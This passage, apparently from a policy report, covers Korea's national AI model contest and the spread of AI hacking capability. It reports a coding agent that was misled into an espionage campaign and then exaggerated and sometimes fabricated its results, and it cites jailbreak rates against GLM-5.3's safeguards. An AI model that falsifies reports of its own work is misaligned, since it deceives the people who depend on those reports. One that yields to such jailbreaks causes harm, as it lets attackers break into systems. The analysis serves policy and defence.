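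In practice, the ministry's test was whether a model's weights were newly initialised. It does not seem to have applied the rest of its definition as strictly. Motif, which joined the contest later, took most of its pretraining data from Nvidia and parts of its design from DeepSeek. Requiring a wholly home-made design and dataset would probably have eliminated every contestant.

The exclusion is weak evidence about Naver's ability to build. Naver trained a 204-billion-parameter Korean language model in 2021. A competent builder may borrow an encoder to save time, so a borrowed encoder can disqualify a model without showing that its maker couldn't have trained its own.

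### The charge against Upstage

Around the start of January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, made a more serious charge against Solar Open, Upstage's first entry. He argued that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which would mean Upstage had fine-tuned a Chinese model and presented it as its own.

The suspicion was plausible. Upstage had become known in 2023 for SOLAR 10.7B, which started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a French model. Solar Open's layout is also very similar to GLM's. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that Upstage deliberately stayed close to the proven designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It describes a model with 128 routed experts, eight of which are used for each token, plus one shared expert. But a builder can copy a published layout and still train every weight itself.

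Ko's evidence came from the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that keep the values inside a network in a stable range. He compared the two models' lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional to each other:

cosine similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ ÷ (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

KoreaTechDesk gives the cosine similarity as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's own page gives 0.99. Two unrelated lists of numbers can easily score as high. Suppose the numbers in each list average 1, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1. The average product of a pair is then about 1 × 1 = 1, and the average square in each list is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine similarity is therefore about 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99. A spread of about 0.18 gives 96.8%.

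LayerNorm weights are much like these lists, because they usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later acknowledged that the shared average can inflate the similarity, and that 0.99 is meaningful only when compared with the figures for other pairs of models.

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session in Seoul to show training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. The loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on a general knowledge test rose. Upstage had also compared the models by Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and reported no overlap in what they had learned. The Pearson correlation between the two invented lists above would be close to zero.

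Another part of Upstage's reply was much weaker evidence than the checkpoints. According to Digital Today, Kim argued that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different. That share is about 400,000 of the model's 102 billion parameters. Ko hadn't compared the rest, so the small share shows how narrow the accusation's evidence was, but it doesn't show that everything else differed.

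As part of the ministry's further checks on Solar Open, a panel of ten outside specialists examined the teams' technical reports and training logs in January, and Upstage advanced. Upstage's history also bears on whether adapters can become builders. The company spent years extending other developers' models, then trained two large ones of its own in about a year once it had a government-supported pretraining project.

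Solar Open 2 complicates the rule about new weights. Upstage carried over 5.69 billion parameters from its first model, about 2% of the new model's total, and trained the rest in full pretraining. The reuse doesn't make Solar Open 2 foreign, because the first model was also Upstage's. But an assessor can't establish its origin from the second run's records alone and also has to keep the evidence of the first model's origin.

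### Better tests of where a model came from

A sound test compares more of the model and checks the result against the similarity expected by chance. The large weight matrices suit this test because their values scatter around zero, so no shared average inflates the result. For two unrelated matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, chance similarity is typically around 1 ÷ √16,777,216, or 0.00024. An ordinary fine-tuned copy stays close to 1, since fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly. Even a similarity of 0.1 is far above chance and would need an explanation.

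Someone who has copied a model can hide this from a direct comparison of weights by reordering the network's units. Many units are interchangeable, so reordering them consistently throughout the model moves the weights without changing its answers. Testers can get around this by first matching each unit with its nearest counterpart in the other model, or by comparing quantities that reordering doesn't change.

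Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford turned the same property into a statistical test in 2025. If two models began from independent random weights, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The test measures how similar the models are with their units in the original order, then shuffles one model's units 999 times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the chance that the original order gives a higher similarity than all 999 shuffles is one in a thousand. The researchers tried the test on 210 pairs of open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a version for models whose owners may have disguised them.

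When a model's weights are secret, an assessor can only compare its answers with those of other models. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues proposed giving the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, then checking whether the suspect agrees with the parent unusually often. In their trials, 90–95% of the models flagged as derived were derived, and the method found 80–90% of all the derived models. The models tested had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the method may work less well on frontier models.

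Weight comparisons also can't detect distillation into a new network. Zhu's test classifies a student model as independent if it starts from random weights and trains on a stronger model's text, however much it learned from that text. The data records therefore matter even if a model passes every weight comparison.

### Why Motif lost

Three teams remained after Naver Cloud was excluded and NC AI, which had missed the benchmark standard, was removed. The ministry added Motif, and the four teams submitted new models for a second round. On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although Motif 3 had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. The model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026).

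Motif objected, and on 27 August the ministry published everyone's marks. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) list them in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*; the last column gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
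| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

Motif complained that the formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The lead shrank because the index had a weight of 25 out of 100, and a quarter of 16 is four. The other 15 benchmark points came from a government test that included Korean and safety, on which Motif came last, though only 0.7 points behind the winner.

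The user evaluations decided the result. Ratings by 49 heads of AI start-ups were worth 15 points, and ratings by 185 members of the public were worth ten. Without these evaluations, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead. The public's ratings alone made no difference to who advanced. The experts' marks for the four teams were only 2.4 points apart, so they mattered less than the argument about them suggested.

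Ryu praised Motif's technology but said it had rated somewhat lower on usability and applicability. The ministry also credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial use and Upstage with putting its model into the Daum web portal. It said it had consulted the teams about the criteria several times and that none had objected to the final version.

Motif asked how the experts had reached their marks and whether the users had known whose model they were testing. On 10 September the government rejected the objection in a notice that gave no specific reasons, according to 김 (2026) in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*. The ministry promised to explain separately. One rival contestant, otherwise unsympathetic to Motif's campaign, told 장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, that nobody could tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what they had based their marks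 on.

Rivals also complained about Motif's dealings with AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data aimed at models' weak spots. AfterQuery had announced that it was Motif 3's "sole data partner" and advertised the model's results on several tests, two of which count towards the Artificial Analysis index. Motif's chief executive said in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* (서, 2026) that Motif had bought varied agent tasks to make the model more useful, and that better scores followed from that.

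Both sides could be partly right. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). But a model can improve on a type of task without memorising any questions, and the gain may not carry over to other work. Rivals suggested that Motif publish its scores from before and after it used the data, which would be a fair request to make of any developer.

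Gachon University professor 이 (2026) defends the ministry's weighting in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, arguing that a contest that relied mainly on one private index would have spent public money on raising scores on that index. The professor still considers a panel of ten experts too small to control 35 points, and wants usability measured by repeatable tasks instead of impressions.

Counting usability was reasonable for choosing a model that Korean companies will use, but it adds a lot of noise to a measure of building capacity, because the quality of a website can raise or lower a model's score regardless of how good the model is. Motif came last, but its technical report and series of three models are stronger evidence that it can build than its rank is evidence that it can't. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG each produced a second model within about a year, which is also more useful evidence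 than a ranking.

### The final round and the moving target

The three remaining teams are in the final round. Work runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose two winners in mid-February, as 이 (2026) reports in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. Each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, which the ministry values at about 40 billion won, or about $30 million. That works out to nearly $7 per chip-hour, more than twice the $2.90 used earlier to estimate Motif's costs, so an assessor should compare programmes by chip-hours rather than money.

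The government has decided that the contest is too small to reach the frontier. Ryu said officials began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. They now plan a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money and matching private investment. That is about 39 times the value of the chips in the final round. The programme will be open to companies outside the contest, but its structure was still undecided in October.

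*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt the arrangement. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies to prefer a successful frontier model, which would leave little reason to keep the national one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what it is aiming for, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The original goal of 95% had the same problem, because a team can improve steadily and still fall further below that mark if frontier models improve faster.

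The contest therefore shows that South Korea has at least four teams that can train a large model, and that three of them have done so twice under scrutiny. None has kept pace with the leaders, and it isn't yet clear that a much bigger budget would let one do so.

### Data centres, adapted models and trained models

Few other governments have opened their national projects to this much inspection, but the same questions can be put to the public record. National announcements tend to mix three achievements: having data centres, adapting a foreign model and training a new one. The table gives examples of each:

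| Country | Data centres and chips | Adapted models | Models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE | K2 Think, from Alibaba's Qwen | Falcon 180B, K2-V2 |
| India | Subsidised pool of over 38,000 chips | Sarvam-M, from Mistral Small | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer | Swallow, from Meta's Llama | LLM-jp-3 172B, PLaMo-100B |
| France | Mistral's site near Paris | An early model for customers, from Llama 2 | Mistral 7B to Mistral Large 3 |

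The best evidence of the United Arab Emirates' ability to build AI models has little to do with its largest data centre, Stargate UAE. Under plans announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 will build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The site would show that the country can finance and power a great many chips, but not that anyone in Abu Dhabi can train a model on them.

The United Arab Emirates became a builder using someone else's data centre. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented through Amazon. By the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), the run took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute reported about 7 million chip-hours, which works out to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 48% of the A100's theoretical speed. That is at the high end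 of the normal range, so the reported chip-hours are consistent with the estimated compute.

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, moved from adapting models to building them more recently. Its September 2025 reasoning model, K2 Think, started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That December it released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, along with its data, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. These materials are almost exactly what an assessor should ask for. It is harder to tell where the capacity resides, because the university's model-building institute also has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. If the people who trained the model are based there, the Emirates may own it but have little of the know-how at home.

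India's main contender, Sarvam, took a similar route. In April 2025 the government chose it to build a national model and promised it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. The following month Sarvam released Sarvam-M, made by post-training a French model, and critics asked what was Indian about it. In February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That training took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which all 4,096 chips could complete in about five days at the speed assumed above. Computing power was clearly not the obstacle, and Sarvam could have used most of its allocation for experiments. If it follows these models with a better one, that would be strong evidence that it can build.

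Japan has spread its effort over many groups. Its National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3 172B from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens and released it in December 2024, and the start-up Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B. Researchers in Tokyo made the Swallow models by further pretraining Meta's Llama on Japanese text. They said so openly, and this was probably a better use of the money for many Japanese users. Japan can build models from scratch, but counting all its Japanese-language models as examples would greatly exaggerate how often it has done so.

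The three founders of the French company Mistral already had experience with large language models. Arthur Mensch had helped write the scaling-law paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and the other two had worked on Llama at Meta. They started the company in April 2023 and released Mistral 7B five months later, which would have been remarkably fast for people without that experience. Mistral has released models steadily since then. It says it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with 41 billion active parameters, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

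Even so, Mistral sometimes started from another company's model. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked an early model, which Mensch said the company had retrained from Llama 2 to start serving a few customers quickly. An assessor who had seen only that model would have taken Mistral for a fine-tuner. Mistral also rented its first chips and did not announce a large computing site of its own until 2025, after two years of building models. By August 2026, however, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 staff had overtaken this experienced French builder on the index used by the Korean ministry, where the start-up's Motif 3 ranked above every other model from outside the United States and China.

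## What the gap means for the spread of dangerous capabilities

Most of the harm people fear from AI requires only the capacity to operate a model. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network needs a model that is good at hacking and somewhere to run it, but it doesn't matter who trained the model. The same is true of fraud, propaganda and advice on making a weapon.

Building capacity matters when an actor wants something nobody else offers. A state might want a model that finds software flaws its opponents' best models miss, or to keep training stronger models after other countries have agreed to stop. It might also want skills that existing builders have deliberately left out. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Someone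 who only downloads that model would get the reduced hacking ability.

A finished model also brings its user closer to causing some harms than others. A capable enough model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish because the attack happens entirely on computers, but a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and a model can only advise the people who do it.

### Four ways to get a capability

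An actor can use a provider's service, download released weights, steal weights or train a model of its own.

Using a service takes the least technical skill. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group falsely described the work to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive security testing, and used the agent for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent's reports exaggerated its results and sometimes included fabricated ones, so people had to check them. The group needed to know how to plan a campaign and spot a false result, but it needed no chips of its own. It also depended on Anthropic, which could see the group's activity and close its accounts.

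Users of released weights don't depend on that company, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Running a model as large as K3 takes eight or more data-centre chips and a few engineers, but many attackers could skip that work by renting the model from a host. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in August 2026, to attack web browsers in an offline test. They called the test a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.AI's.

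Theft is usually the hardest way to get a finished model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to gain access to a developer's weights. They sorted attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and judged that no developer could yet expect to stop the top level. The size of the file gives some protection. K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection and about two weeks at a hundredth of that speed, so a developer that limits outgoing traffic has more time to notice a theft.

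Insiders can make theft much easier. The first Llama model appeared publicly online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers, and an early Mistral model leaked through a customer's employee. A thief still has to run the model without its developer's software or support, and doesn't get the next version. But a thief that already builds models could learn more from stolen weights than from using the model through a service, because it could compute the model's output probabilities and distil from those instead of from text alone.

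Training a model takes the most skill and leaves the actor least dependent on others. Motif 3 suggests that training can cost as little as $15 million, but that buys a model that trails the frontier, and an attacker satisfied with such a model can download one instead. Training therefore makes sense mainly when nobody will sell or publish what the actor wants.

### How skilled the attacker is

How much a model adds to a threat, usually called marginal risk, depends on what the attacker could already do. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before they test a model: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test of whether a model could help "a malicious actor" can give opposite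 results for a lone student and a patient, well-funded group.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly grades hacking tasks by the experience they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years of experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit someone with more than ten. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier.

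A model that can do work that normally takes ten years' experience changes little for an intelligence agency that already employs people with that experience, except that the agency can attack more targets. A complete beginner may not know what to ask the model for or what to do with a stolen password. The largest change is probably for competent criminals who know how to profit from a break-in but previously could not write the code to exploit a flaw.

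### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of K3's weights. The assessment used two main tests of the model's hacking ability.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

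The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines the institutes' results with the ExploitBench average for leading US models given by Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

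| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was the best open-weight model the institutes had tested, but it was clearly behind the leaders, especially at the final and most dangerous stage of writing an exploit. It fully succeeded in the simulated network in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built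 with a route to the end.

The institutes ran the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not how much each would help a criminal. For a criminal who can't get past an American provider's safeguards, K3 may be more useful despite its lower scores.

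The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

### How many months behind

The usual way to express such a gap in time is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index of general ability and counts only closed models that were public. Epoch AI averages the lag on its own index since January 2026. CAISI has matched GLM-5.2 with earlier American models, both overall and on hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index made up of hacking tests. With AISI's results, the estimates are:

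| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The best available, 2026 average | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
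| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the differences come from timing. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The lag also depends on Chinese developers. Based on Raschka's two results, the best open-weight model would be about six months behind instead of three if they stopped publishing.

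It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its 2026 figure is shorter. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But METR earlier estimated a doubling time of four months for the leading models, so the difference may depend on which models Mozilla counted.

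AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Those models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Barry later estimated a longer gap, which suggests that those jumps may have widened it again.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is a good example of how long a capability stays with its first builders. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access to only a few large technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an article from the American think tank IAPS.

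Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That puts their release at about 28 August:

from Anthropic's announcement to open weights: 7 April to 28 August, or 143 days

from first known use by Anthropic's staff to open weights: 24 February to 28 August, or 185 days

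By this count, the capability took five to six months to spread from Anthropic to anyone with enough chips. Anthropic's partners used part of that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, chose the tests, but Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI also met no resistance from GLM-5.3.

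GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but probably not as well. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 about six to seven months before GLM-5.3, around late January to late February. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. So a first version of the capability took 143 days to spread, and a full match for Mythos Preview would take longer.

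### The cost of an attack

Ament and colleagues tested what an operator could do with GLM-5.3 during the patch gap, the time between when a software maker publishes the code for a security fix and when users receive the update. During that time, anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to turn the fixes for Firefox into a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

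The $1,000 figure, a bit like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, leaves out the work that led up to it. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic setting for the attacks. They spent about the same amount on Chrome, which GLM-5.3 never broke into. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but such a hacker might not have known how to set it up.

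Costs like these fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as a faster fall than for any other transformative technology in history. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

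If the Firefox attack became cheaper at the average rate, it would cost about $77 after a year and $6 after two. This is only an illustration, because an attack on software that people keep fixing may not follow a trend in test scores. Open-weight models are already cheaper to use than similar closed ones. At list prices, AISI's longest runs on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, and both models got equally far.

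The cost of building falls more slowly than the cost of operating, because better methods cut it only about 2.8-fold a year, before counting any savings from cheaper chips. On these trends, an old capability becomes affordable to operators much faster than to builders.

### Know-how in weapons programmes

Studies of weapons programmes give reasons to expect dangerous capabilities to spread slowly. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers relied on computer simulations but needed judgement to know when to believe them, and new designers learned that judgement over years of working with experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing and testing bombs for long enough, this knowledge would die with the people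 who had it, and their successors would have to reinvent part of it even with all the documents.

The early bomb programmes partly support the argument. The United States tested its first bomb about three years after starting the Manhattan Project in 1942. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies, but still needed four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945. Britain took almost six years from its formal decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But much of this time was spent making plutonium, so missing know-how slowed the design less than the dates suggest.

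Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American scholar of biological weapons, found similar problems in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, needed years and experienced staff from elsewhere to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet facilities had already developed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but never killed anyone with them. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes many such failures to poor organisation as well as missing skills. Secrecy made both worse, because people who can't discuss their work freely learn little from one another.

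This research applies well to building AI models, as Meta's failure with Behemoth suggests. A group that tried to train a frontier model in secret would face the problems Ouagrham-Gormley describes and would also have to obtain many chips without anyone noticing.

### Finished weights, published recipes and coaching

The argument from tacit knowledge is much weaker for operators because the weights are a finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, and Soviet engineers then had to make one. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 has the working model and doesn't need to know how Z.AI trained it to write exploits.

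Operators do need some know-how. Ament and colleagues had to spend most of their money before they found a method that worked, and the spies who used Anthropic's agent had to recognise when it had made something up. But an attacker who has worked out a method can put it into software and pass it on, while a bomb designer can't pass on judgement that way.

Builders benefit from published recipes, such as those from Ai2 and Motif, but the recipes help more with becoming a builder than with becoming a leader.

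It is harder to say how much a model can coach its user through physical work. Zhang summarises OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The questions covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biologists pick up in the laboratory. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The models' weights apparently contain at least some of the knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi might have expected to stay in people's heads.

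Answering questions about laboratory work is still different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

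People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such programmes have laboratories and staff but lack some of the experience a good adviser could supply. This is worrying, though failing to rule out such help is much weaker than showing that it happens.

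### Many operators or a few new builders

The gap between operating and building leaves two risks that are easy to confuse. One is that many actors will operate strong models. The other is that a few new builders, not bound by any agreement that existing builders accept, will train models more dangerous than any that others have released.

Widespread ability to operate dangerous AI is much nearer than widespread ability to build it, and for hacking it has arrived. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and an attack that worked against a major browser cost about $1,000 to run. Moonshot's decision to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may not have changed much. However, Ament and colleagues noted before the model's release that Moonshot's early results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

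The spread of dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily spread harm, because defenders can use the same models. People began to speak of a "Black October" after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but thinks the strain on those responding may be a sign that the system is working. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers have so far mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a model.

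Even the first risk is less certain for biological weapons. The models are already widespread, but there is little evidence that they enable people to complete the laboratory work, so it would be a mistake to treat the Firefox result as a forecast for biology.

New builders are a more distant risk. Even Motif, which built a good model unusually quickly, was behind the leaders. Anyone trying to surpass them would also need to run experiments at their scale, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider out of reach for all but a handful of states.

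The risk would arrive sooner if an agreement left out a developer already close behind the leaders. If the leading American developers stopped improving their models and Moonshot did not, Moonshot, with a lag of three to seven months, might reach their level within a year, even if its progress slowed once it had no newer models to copy or distil. Such an agreement therefore depends much more on a few known developers than on the dozens of countries that might one day train a model.

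The two risks are also linked, because operators can only spread what builders release. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, the attackers who can now use it freely would have had to get past a provider's safeguards or wait for another open-weight model. One new builder that publishes its weights can therefore do more to spread a dangerous capability than thousands of additional operators.

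## Which rules reach operators and which reach builders

A government that wants to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities can regulate the organisations that train models or the far larger number that run them. It can also control what passes between them: chips, rented computing power, published weights and access to a provider's service. Governments had tried or proposed all of these by December 2026. The AI laws now in force apply mainly to builders and do little about someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

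### Duties that begin at a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a legal line set at a given amount of training compute. Its main advantage is that a developer knows whether it will cross the line long before anyone can test the finished model, because it plans its computing before the main training run.

The EU's AI Act uses two such thresholds. A model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose AI model under guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the provider of such a model must do: keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

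The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole European market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

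These duties fall on builders because the Act defines a provider as whoever develops or commissions a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whatever the price and wherever the developer is located. If a developer uploads weights to a public site, the developer, not the site, is the provider. However, if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider and has to summarise training data it may never have seen.

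The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. €15 million is about the estimated computing cost of Motif's whole model. Amendments that entered into force that July delayed other parts of the Act, but National Law Review reports that they left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

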